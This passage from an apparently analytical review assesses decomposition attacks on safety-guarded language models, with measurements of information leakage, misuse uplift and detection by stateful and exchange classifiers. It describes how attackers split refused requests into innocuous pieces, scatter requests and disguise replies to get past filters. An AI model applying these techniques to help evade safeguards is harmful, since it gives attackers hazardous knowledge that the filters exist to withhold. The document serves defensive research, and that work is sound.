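Glukhov and colleagues used the measure to compare a decomposition attack with a conventional jailbreak that keeps rewording a request. In both attacks, a small model questioned a larger, protected one and then answered a multiple-choice question. The researchers could read the small model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave each option. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from a public set that stands in for hazardous knowledge. A safety filter flagged all of these questions when they were submitted directly.

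On the biology questions, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average against 0.43 for the jailbreak when Mistral 7B was the attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 when it was Llama 3.1 8B. On the chemistry questions, the averages were 0.48 against 0.32 with Mistral and 0.38 against 0.16 with Llama. All of these differences were statistically significant except the chemistry result with Mistral, which could easily have been chance. Decomposition also triggered the filters less often. The paper doesn't state whether it measured leakage in bits or natural logarithms. Going from an even guess among four options to certainty would score 2 in bits or about 1.39 in natural logarithms.

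Part of the advantage probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The jailbreak had to get a clear answer to a question the filter was known to flag, while decomposition never needed to ask that question and could take something useful from every reply. This advantage is realistic, but its size depends on the filter.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports a larger test with four protected models, three attacking models and 744 questions in three subjects. Decomposition again leaked more on average, even from a model that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material. It often failed when the attacking model wrote smaller questions that made no sense out of context. Some questions also have no useful parts, such as a request for a school's telephone number, which general questions about telephones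 can't reveal.

These models are all old now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Experts had not considered the test questions explicitly dangerous, and greater confidence in a multiple-choice answer falls far short of showing that a model would help someone cause harm.

### How leakage adds up

A developer who wants to limit leakage in advance can't wait to see what each person learned, so Glukhov and colleagues define an expected leakage. It adds up the gains in confidence for every forbidden answer, averaged over the replies the model might give. This resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. However, expected leakage ignores gains in confidence about permissible answers, since the developer has no reason to object to those, even when the question is dangerous.

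Let ε be the most that any single answer can leak on this measure, whatever the question and whatever the person already believed, within some chosen range of starting beliefs. The composition bound for *k* answers is then

*total expected leakage ≤ kε + D*

where *D* measures how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. The bound applies to a safeguard that keeps no record of earlier questions, so it also covers someone who opens a new conversation each time. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, derive a different bound for separate conversations, based on how closely a model matches its training data.

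In the locker case, all 16 codes are forbidden answers, because any of them could be the winning code, which the pupil must not learn. A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit about the code on average, so ε is 1. The answers are fixed once the prize is in its locker, so *D* is 0. Four answers can therefore leak at most four bits, and here they leak all four. The limit has to cover pupils with other starting beliefs too, including one who has already narrowed the search to two lockers, so the 0.125 bits in the first row of the table can't serve as ε. That figure describes a pupil who starts with 16 possibilities, and it counts only the code that turns out to be right.

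*D* can be large. Suppose the lockers are numbered from 0 to 15 and the chatbot gives two answers. The first is a random number from 0 to 15. The second is that random number plus the number of the winning locker, starting again from 0 after 15. Neither answer reveals anything on its own, so ε is 0 for this pair. But anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second to find the winning locker, so all four bits of leakage are in *D*. According to Glukhov and colleagues, *D* disappears if the model's answers are deterministic or independent of one another once the secret is fixed, which could happen when every answer depends on a single true value.

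Real questions about a technical subject may not meet that condition. A general description and the details of a particular field can each reveal little about the forbidden answer until someone combines them, as with the two numbers. A limit on single answers would then miss most of the leakage from abstraction-then-specification. The size of *D* for real models and subjects is unknown.

The rate of leakage also depends on how much the operator displays. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied attacks that try to discover some hidden property of a model, such as whether an instruction will trigger a harmful reply. In tests on seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw its numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. Hiding the scores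 is an easy way to slow such attacks. It would do less against someone who wants the content of an ordinary answer, which the operator has to show for the model to be useful.

### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues propose a simple way to enforce a limit, based on a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. The model writes its reply as usual, but the user receives it only with probability *t*. Otherwise the user gets a blank or another message that reveals nothing. If the limit is ε and the worst single reply would leak *L* on average, the developer sets *t* to ε/*L*, or to 1 if *L* is already within the limit.

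Suppose the school will accept one bit of expected leakage over four questions about the lockers. Each answer may then leak a quarter of a bit. A full answer leaks one bit, so *t* is 1/4. On average, the pupil will receive one answer and three blanks. But the guarantee covers only the average, and one pupil in 256 will receive all four answers and find the prize.

The guarantee also requires a cap on the number of questions. A pupil who gets a blank can ask again and will get an answer after four tries on average. If the school allows 100 questions and still accepts only one bit in total, it has to set *t* to 1/100. Someone with several accounts can exceed the cap unless the school can link the accounts.

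Withholding answers directly reduces the model's value to honest users. If a blank is worth nothing to them, the expected value of each exchange falls to *t* times what it was, so a model that answers a quarter of the time is a quarter as useful on those questions. To stop one pupil who already has the list of clashing exams, the school would have to withhold answers about coloured dots from everyone doing the homework.

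A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism with such a limit faces a ceiling. They measure an honest user's benefit by how much information a reply gives about the user's own question. That benefit can't exceed the sum of three amounts:

*benefit ≤ ε + H + P*

*H* is the uncertainty someone would still have about the honest question if they knew the forbidden answer. *P* is how much the reply reveals about permissible answers to the forbidden question. The forbidden question and starting belief that make *H + P* smallest set the ceiling.

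A caretaker who wants to know which floor to unlock for the prize-giving needs one bit, upstairs or downstairs. Anyone who knew the winning locker would also know the floor, so *H* is 0. Every code is forbidden, so *P* is 0 too. With a limit of a quarter of a bit, the caretaker can learn at most a quarter of a bit on average, whatever the mechanism. Knowing the locker would not help a teacher who asks about French verbs, so in that case *H* is large and the ceiling on what the teacher can learn hardly matters.

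Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". Their proof supports this wherever honest and harmful users need the same knowledge, but it doesn't establish how often they do. The overlap is probably small for most subjects and large in dual-use fields, where researchers and others with good reasons to ask would get less useful answers.

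Differential privacy is easier to apply to personal records than to dangerous technical knowledge, because the facts it must protect are about individuals while the useful facts are about the group. Someone studying library fines wants the average over thousands of pupils, and noise that hides one pupil barely changes it. With dangerous technical knowledge, the developer may need to protect the general facts themselves, and honest users often want those same facts. Adding noise would then damage the useful information as much as the harmful information.

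### What the framework has to assume

The guarantees depend on starting beliefs, a clear forbidden answer and a worst case over all questions. The locker case has all three, but open-ended technical help does not.

Researchers can read an attacking model's starting beliefs from its probabilities, but the operator of a public chatbot can't do this with a person. The framework therefore covers a range of possible beliefs. A narrow range may leave out the people who matter most, while a wide one will include someone who lacks only the last piece, and almost any relevant answer leaks a lot to that person. Database researchers faced the same problem. Ashby and colleagues describe a common "closed-world assumption" that people draw inferences only from what is in the database, and warn that real adversaries also use outside knowledge and common sense. In abstraction-then-specification, that outside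 knowledge may be most of what the person needs.

Another difficulty is that the proof of the composition bound assumes that beliefs follow the rules of probability perfectly, which means that a person has already drawn every conclusion their knowledge supports. Under this assumption, a pupil with the list of clashes has all the information needed for the timetable, and a worked solution adds nothing. In practice the pupil may be unable to find the solution alone. The experiments avoid this problem because they measure the attacking model's actual beliefs before and after. The theorems don't avoid it, and this matters because much of the technical help people want from a language model consists of working things out.

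The need for a well-defined forbidden answer causes the most trouble. A multiple-choice question has one right option. A yes-or-no fact about a model's confidential instructions also has one right answer, so *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) can study whether ordinary replies reveal it. But most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions. If each of the pupil's five exams can go in any of three hours, there are 243 possible timetables, and 24 of them avoid every clash. Suppose the pupil starts with equal belief in all 243. Learning one timetable that works, and putting all belief in it, scores log₂(243), or about 7.9 bits. Learning all 24, and dividing belief equally among them, scores only log₂(243/24), or about 3.3 bits, even though the pupil then knows more.

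One could repair this example by treating all 24 timetables as a single answer. That works only if someone can list the acceptable solutions, which is unlikely for a long technical task where solutions vary in quality and partial ones may be useful. Even for the intelligence agency's telephone book, Ashby and colleagues insist that somebody must decide, before writing a rule, whether the secret is the agency's total size, the strength of each department or the names of special employees. Some researchers they cite consider rules based on the size of a collection fundamentally unsound. A belief score also leaves out practical skill, since a person can be certain of the right method and still be unable to carry it out.

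The choice of average is also open to dispute. If a model reveals the whole locker code in one reply out of 100 and nothing in the rest, its average leakage is only 0.04 bits. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), a proposal for combining several models, instead uses maximal leakage, which measures how much a reply can improve someone's best chance of guessing the secret or anything that depends on it. Here, the chance of guessing the code rises from 6.25% to about 7.2%, so the maximal leakage is about 0.2 bits. This is five times the average leakage, but still small for a model that sometimes reveals the whole code.

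Finally, the limit ε has to hold for every question anyone could ask. With the composition bound, the developer doesn't have to check every combination of questions, but still has to find the single question that leaks the most. For a database, this leak is often easy to calculate. In a count of pupils who owe a fine, one pupil's record can change the answer by at most one, and the designer can choose the noise to match. Nobody has a comparable calculation for requests in ordinary language. Developers can try many questions and record the largest leak they find, but the true worst case may be larger, so a value of *t* based on their tests could be too permissive.

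## How much do staged questions help someone who would be refused?

A measure of leaked information does not show whether anyone completed a task that they could not have completed otherwise. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried to measure this directly. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, they define misuse uplift as

*uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)*

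Here *r_attack* is the share of tasks an attacker gets right with the protected model's help, and *r_weak* is the share a weaker, unguarded model gets right alone. The weaker model represents what the attacker already has.

Suppose a school has 100 hard timetabling problems. An old chatbot with no rules solves 20 of them. The school's own chatbot refuses all 100, but a pupil solves 50 by asking it smaller questions and combining the replies with the old chatbot's help. The uplift is 30 percentage points, because the 20 problems the old chatbot could solve alone don't count. A test of attack success rate might have counted them.

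### What a fair test needs

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a weak unguarded model and a strong safe one could together complete more harmful tasks than either could alone. The paper concluded that testing each model separately was inadequate. Brown and colleagues built on this idea but objected that strong models did not refuse the example tasks, so an attacker would have had no need to split the tasks up.

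A fair test therefore needs tasks that the protected model refuses. The weak model must also fail them without help, because if it could already solve 95 of 100 problems, help could add at most five points. Finally, a strong model must be able to do the tasks when nothing makes it refuse. Otherwise a low score might be credited to the safeguard when the model simply didn't know the answer.

Existing tests did not meet these conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused less than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, the public set used in the leakage experiments. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, even fairly weak models did well after a simple jailbreak, and most models scored above 80%.

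### How thousands of candidates became 50 questions

Brown and colleagues built a pipeline called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to find tasks that meet all three conditions. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions as harder and more harmful ones, which produced 4,800 candidates. Several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The researchers kept only the refused questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five tries, which left 50 in biology. They made 15 cybersecurity questions the same way.

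The paper's appendix gives a different starting total, 7,500 candidates across three rounds (3,000, 2,000 and 2,500). These yielded 57 biology questions, from which the researchers removed the seven most similar. By either total, the researchers kept about 1% of the candidates.

The filters make the test more informative, but each has a weakness. The "correct" answer is the one the strong models agreed on, so a mistake they all made would count as correct. The refusal filter used Claude models, so models from other companies might still answer the questions. The difficulty filter seems to have worked well. Across ten models, scores on the new questions correlated at 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP scores.

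### Asking directly and asking in pieces

Brown and colleagues tried four ordinary jailbreaks and two versions of a decomposition attack on seven protected models. Each attack could send at most 12 requests to the protected model per question. In the decomposition attacks, Qwen2.5-7B, a small unguarded model, combined the answers. The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly.

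| Protected model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Decomposition, earlier version | Decomposition, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
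| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Decomposition had its biggest advantage on GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly and resisted ordinary jailbreaks fairly well. When requests were split into smaller questions, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, but the attack still worked because those answers contained enough to be useful. Across the models, decomposition did better where the protected model answered more of the smaller questions.

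On most other models, ordinary jailbreaks did as well or better. The best jailbreak beat the earlier version of decomposition on every model except GPT-5. The newer version beat the best jailbreak on GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o, roughly matched it on the two Claude models, and did worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Choosing the best of four jailbreaks for each model gives jailbreaks a slight advantage in this comparison, but a determined attacker would do the same.

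As in the leakage experiments, decomposition probably did better on GPT-5 because it never required asking the forbidden question. But these results don't show that staged questions are the best attack on well-protected models, because there are stronger jailbreaks than the four tested. Zhu and colleagues found one that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers in 92–100% of cases on three Claude models and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

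Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini answered most of the questions correctly when asked directly, so the questions don't meet the refusal condition for these models, and an attacker would have had little reason to use staged questions. The cybersecurity questions had the same problem to a lesser degree, because models refused them less often. This partly explains why decomposition helped less in cybersecurity than in biology.

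### How much of the gain is uplift?

The attack raised GPT-5's score by about 49 percentage points, from 1.3% to 50.6%, but the misuse uplift was nearer 25 points. The 1.3% comes from asking GPT-5 directly and counting each refusal as a wrong answer. Someone who is refused can still guess, and a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The weak model scored close to that level.

One can also estimate how many answers the attacker really knew. If the attacker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is

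*score = k + (1 − k)/4*

A score of 50.6% then corresponds to a *k* of about 34%, and 45.3% to about 27%. On this rough model, the attacker could use GPT-5's answers to work out between a quarter and a third of the questions.

Even 25% may be too low a baseline. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models saw only the answer options for WMDP's biology questions. On 31.81% of the questions, all three picked the right option. If they had been guessing independently at random, all three would have been right less than 2% of the time, so the options must have contained clues to the answers. Brown and colleagues started from WMDP questions and may have carried over some of these clues, although their difficulty filter probably removed the questions that weak models could guess most easily.

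One of the paper's control experiments provides a more useful baseline. The small model answered the smaller questions itself and combined the answers, with no strong model involved, and scored between 27.6% and 33.2%. Using GPT-5's answers instead added about 17 to 23 points, which is still a substantial gain from a model that refuses nearly all of the original questions outright.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 50 questions. The reported margins of error for decomposition are about two points, but a different set of 50 questions could easily have changed the result by more. For a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone could produce a standard error as high as 7 points.

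The choice of weak model matters even more. Brown and colleagues also tried replacing the small model with larger open models, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, an uplift of 10 points. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without help. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused some questions. A version that never refused would probably have scored higher alone and gained less.

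Qwen3's result may be slightly misleading. A Qwen3 model was one of those whose agreement determined the correct answers, which would have tended to raise Qwen3's unaided score. Qwen3 also gained 12 points when the protected model was Gemini 2.5 instead of GPT-5, so it could still benefit from a stronger or more willing model.

Misuse uplift therefore shrinks as freely available models improve, even if the protected model's safeguards stay the same. Brown and colleagues argue that the measure will remain useful because open models have usually trailed the best proprietary ones by at least six months. They add that an attacker who already has an equally good model could still benefit from a company's faster hardware and better tools.

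### What splitting a task costs

When a model is willing to answer, splitting the question usually makes the result worse. Brown and colleagues found that decomposition scored lower than asking directly on WMDP questions, which models rarely refuse. The attack therefore probably doesn't work simply by giving the models more chances to think. When the strong model would refuse, splitting the question helps because it gives the attacker some access to knowledge that the model would otherwise withhold.

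Splitting a problem into steps can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, divided harmless maths problems into a fixed series of steps and varied whether the later steps could see the original problem. In the worst case, a model called gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems in one go, 55.5% when every step could see the problem, and 15.0% when each later step saw only the previous step's output. Newer models also lost accuracy, one of them by 37 points.

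Much of the loss occurred when one step passed on the quantities in a problem but not how they were related, as if a pupil told a friend that there were five exams but not which of them clashed. The loss in a decomposition attack is probably smaller than 40 points, because whoever combines the answers still has the whole task in view. But the protected model does not, so its answers may be correct and still not fit together, and the person or model combining them has to notice this.

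### Could a filter have caught the requests?

Brown and colleagues also tested whether filters could tell the attackers' smaller questions from harmless ones. They labelled a request unsafe if it came from one of their refused questions and safe if it came from a WMDP question that models answer freely. Both kinds covered similar subjects, which made them harder to separate than attackers' requests mixed with unrelated ones, such as requests for recipes or homework help. Some requests labelled unsafe may have been harmless on their own, and no filter could reliably identify those from the text alone.

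Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the requests from the same attacks raised its AUC to 0.76 on split requests and 0.89 on jailbreaks, so part of the original failure occurred because the filter hadn't been trained on such requests. But split requests remained harder to detect than jailbreaks even when the defender had examples of the exact attack in use, an advantage defenders don't usually have.

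They next tried a stateful defence that judged users instead of single requests. It kept up to 30 of each user's requests, chosen because the trained filter rated them most suspicious, and a model read them together. With the small trained filter as the reader, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama 3 70B, which could work out how the requests were connected, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

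Keeping the most suspicious requests also worked better than keeping the latest ones, because a long run of harmless requests could push the important ones out of the record. The researchers tested this by varying how many of an attacker's requests were harmful. They set each detector to catch 90% of harmful cases and measured its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Share of the attacker's requests that were harmful | Precision when judging single requests | Precision with the user's record |
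|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Using the user's record kept precision from collapsing when most requests were harmless, but more than four in five alarms were still false. An operator who blocked every flagged account would mostly block innocent people. The paper also lists a "false positive rate" for each setting, but this is the share of alarms that were false (one minus the precision), not the share of harmless users who would set one off. Readers therefore can't use it to work out how many ordinary customers would be affected.

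AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attackers are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of other users. If half of all users are attackers, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one user in 1,000 is an attacker, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

Some newer detectors have done better on their own test data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.90 for 12 of 14 set-ups on records of decomposition attacks. However, some set-ups gave 10% to 31% of harmless records the highest possible score, so no threshold could separate those records from the attacks. The data also differ from those of Brown and colleagues, so better detectors may account for only part of the improvement.

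### Security tasks with a checkable result

Multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses and don't require anyone to finish a piece of work. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used security tasks whose results a computer can check. One set, CyBench, consists of competition puzzles that each have a hidden answer. The other, BountyBench, requires a working demonstration of a known flaw in real software. The demonstration must work on the flawed version and fail on the repaired one.

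The researchers compared four conditions:

- The strong model received the whole task under its provider's normal safeguards.
- It received the whole task with an added instruction to refuse such work.
- A weaker, unguarded local model attempted the task with supporting software that managed its notes and actions.
- The same local model, with the same software, could also consult the strong model, which had the added instruction throughout.

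A task entered the final comparison only if the strong model solved it in the first condition and refused it in the second, and the local model failed it in the third. These criteria are close to those Brown and colleagues set for a fair test, but add a control for the software. Without that control, any benefit of better note-keeping could have been mistaken for help from the strong model. The table shows how many eligible tasks each local model then solved within three attempts.

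| Local model | CyBench with GPT-5.5 | CyBench with Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The strongest local model solved more than half of the eligible puzzles, while the smallest solved 10% with GPT-5.5 and 27% with Opus 4.8. Results also varied between models of similar size. Muse-Glimmer-30B is almost as large as Gemma-4-31B but solved none of its BountyBench tasks. On one of them, it consulted Opus between 18 and 27 times per attempt and failed each time, while Gemma succeeded after three consultations. A model's performance alone did not reliably predict how much it would gain from help. Gemma-4-31B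 and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but with GPT-5.5's help Gemma solved three more and Qwen solved no more.

The percentages are hard to compare because each combination of models has its own list of eligible tasks. Opus's rate (7 of 9) is higher than GPT-5.5's (8 of 14), but Opus solved fewer CyBench tasks in the first condition, so fewer were eligible. The samples are also very small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 79% for 8 of 14, and from about 45% to 94% for 7 of 9.

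The local model may have solved some of the recovered tasks by luck. Suppose it solves a certain task in one attempt out of five. It has about an even chance of failing three times in a row, which would make the task eligible. It would then have about an even chance of solving the task in three more attempts without help. Giving the local model another three unassisted attempts at every eligible task would show how many of the recoveries luck could explain.

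The refusals were also somewhat artificial, because they came from the instruction the researchers added. GPT-5.5 had solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly under its provider's normal safeguards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a refusal rule can fail to contain a capability, but it doesn't show that attackers needed staged questions to get help with these tasks.

### A smaller gain in biology

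Russinovich and colleagues could not repeat this design in biology, where the providers' safeguards often blocked direct requests and there was no automatic way to check the results. Instead, they had a model score written answers out of 100, using criteria from a human expert. Averaged over all the biology requests, Gemma-4-31B scored 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 when it could also consult a protected model, whether GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3.

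The supporting software added 13.0 points and the consultation added 7.8. Comparing only the first and last scores would credit the protected model with 20.8 points, more than two and a half times its measured contribution. Using the protected model's score when asked directly as the baseline would be even more misleading. GPT-5.5 scored about zero in that case because it refused or its filter blocked the requests, but the attacker already had a local model that scored 62.3.

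The software's contribution may be inflated. The software gave the local model some of the context used in the scoring criteria, which could have helped the model meet those criteria. This should not affect the consultation's 7.8 points as much, because the local model had the same context with and without consultation. The consultation also had less room to improve the score. The software closed about 34% of the gap between 62.3 and 100, and the consultation closed about 32% of the remaining gap.

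The judge, Grok-4.3, was also one of the two consulted models, so it might have favored answers that resembled its own. The two consulted models had identical averages, which gives no sign of such a bias but doesn't rule it out.

### Do higher scores mean more real capability?

Judges can disagree about what counts as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply can contain toxic language without doing what the user asked, while a useful harmful answer can be written in neutral language. Technical mistakes are harder still to detect. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted realistic errors in technical answers and checked whether two scoring methods gave the altered answers lower scores. A method that counted important keywords caught 10.5% of the errors, and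 one in which a model compared answers part by part caught 50.9%.

The comparison method matched human experts' choice of the better of two answers 88% of the time, the keyword method 75%, and simply choosing the longer answer 72%. Russinovich and colleagues used a more detailed scoring method than keyword counting, so these error rates don't apply directly to their results. But they are a reason to treat a rise of 7.8 points as evidence that the text looks better, not necessarily that it is more useful.

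Trials with people come closer to measuring real capability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology problems. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, so many probably did not need staged questions. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a test in which a model combines the answers may overestimate what an inexperienced person would achieve.

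*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. People with language models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

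The models in this trial had their safety classifiers switched off. Someone who has to ask in pieces would presumably get less help than someone who can ask freely, so the trial gives a rough upper limit on how much staged questions could have helped similar novices at the time. That limit has probably risen since. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and concluded that wrong advice from the models may partly explain the low uplift. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes.

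Such trials may also overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows which. A malicious person might be more motivated than a paid volunteer or have more time, but might also have worse equipment.

### What carries over to abstraction-then-specification

By the definition of misuse uplift, abstraction-then-specification gives uplift only if the general question is itself too hard for the weak model. The question about five coloured dots gives the pupil no uplift, because an old chatbot or a textbook could answer it. But a college with 400 exams, thousands of clashes and too few rooms might need a strong model to find any timetable that works. A general version of that problem would then be worth taking to the protected model.

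Whoever combines the answers probably matters here too, and may matter more. In the decomposition experiments, the local model had to fit together answers that were already about the subject. In abstraction-then-specification, someone also has to convert the problem and its solution. The large differences between local models in the security tests suggest that many attackers would gain little.

It is harder to predict whether abstract questions would provide more uplift than concrete ones. The protected models refused about half of the split requests in the biology test, and they would probably refuse fewer abstract questions. But each abstract answer would also leave out more of what the attacker needs. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. In the closest related measurement, by Kaunismaa and colleagues, harmless answers from a neighbouring subject closed about 40% of the gap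 between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

The detection figures are probably optimistic for abstract questions. A defence that keeps a user's most suspicious requests works only if some of the requests look suspicious. The pupil's record might contain only a question about dots, and keeping it for longer would not help.

To measure the uplift from abstraction, researchers could have a weak model attempt the same refused tasks twice, once with a general solution it wrote itself and once with one from the protected model. The difference between the two scores would measure the protected model's contribution. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Russinovich and colleagues made this comparison, so their results can't quantify that contribution.

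## What can a safeguard see when it reads the whole conversation?

Many of the filters tested so far checked one request at a time. Operators can also have a filter read the model's reply, the reply together with its request, or the whole conversation so far. A filter that reads more text can catch misuse it would otherwise miss, but it usually takes more compute to run.

### From one request to the whole conversation

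Suppose the school gives its chatbot a filter to block exam timetables. If the filter reads only requests, it stops a pupil who asks for a timetable but may not stop one who asks for help planning next week, even if the chatbot then prints the timetable.

A filter that reads only replies would catch that timetable, whatever the pupil had typed. Replies may also be easier to judge. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that was allowed to flag at most 5% of safe items. It caught 93.2% of harmful replies but only 78.6% of harmful requests. The next best models caught about 66% of each, so the advantage on replies may be specific to this classifier.

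A reply can also look harmless and still contain the answer. Suppose the pupil writes that dots 1 to 5 stand for art, biology, chemistry, drama and French, and asks for the solution in colours. The reply contains only numbers and colours, so a filter that reads only the reply has no basis for blocking it. An exchange classifier also reads the request, so it can detect that "1 and 5 red" puts art and French in the same hour.

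The pupil could instead explain the numbers in the first message, talk about something else, and ask about the dots ten messages later. The latest request and reply would then not mention exams. Only a filter that reads the earlier messages, or keeps some record of them, could link the request to the exams. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends labelling whole conversations because a reply that looks harmless alone can be harmful given what led up to it.

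### Judging a reply with its request

The largest published test of a wider view comes from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. The first version used one classifier for requests and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers scattered the parts of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret the reply without seeing the request.

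A disguise that depends on the request closely resembles abstraction-then-specification inside one conversation, because in both the reply's meaning depends on something established earlier. But these attackers were hiding a specific forbidden request, while someone who starts with an abstract question may not have made one yet.

Disguises can make a model much less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. By the jailbreak tax formula, it lost 56% and 34% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, so the first attack left the model little better than guessing. Both attacks scattered the request and disguised the reply, although a reader could interpret the disguised reply without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned by the gap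 between the two results because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier. It first checks the request, then reads the reply in small batches as the model writes it, along with the preceding text. This lets it stop a reply partway and helps against scattered requests, which often become recognisable when the model starts to reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues describe the classifier as judging replies in their full conversational context, so it may also use earlier messages, but they don't report separate results for long conversations.

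Paid attackers tested each system by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure of the system if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, or about 19 per million, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or about 9 per million.

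The counts are too small to establish the size of the improvement. If both systems had the same failure rate, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time by chance. Even that calculation treats every query as independent, although one skilled attacker can account for several failures. The time attackers needed also favors the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

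### Making the wider view affordable

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the pair of filters it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing power needed by using two stages. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead only to a second check. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

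The first stage of the final version is a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations. These are the internal numbers the model has already computed to write its reply. For each token, or small piece of text, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

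Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, even if the harm starts late. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same question about dots, but one goes on to discuss the school's exams. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the same opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give each position *t* in the text a weight of

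*w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)*

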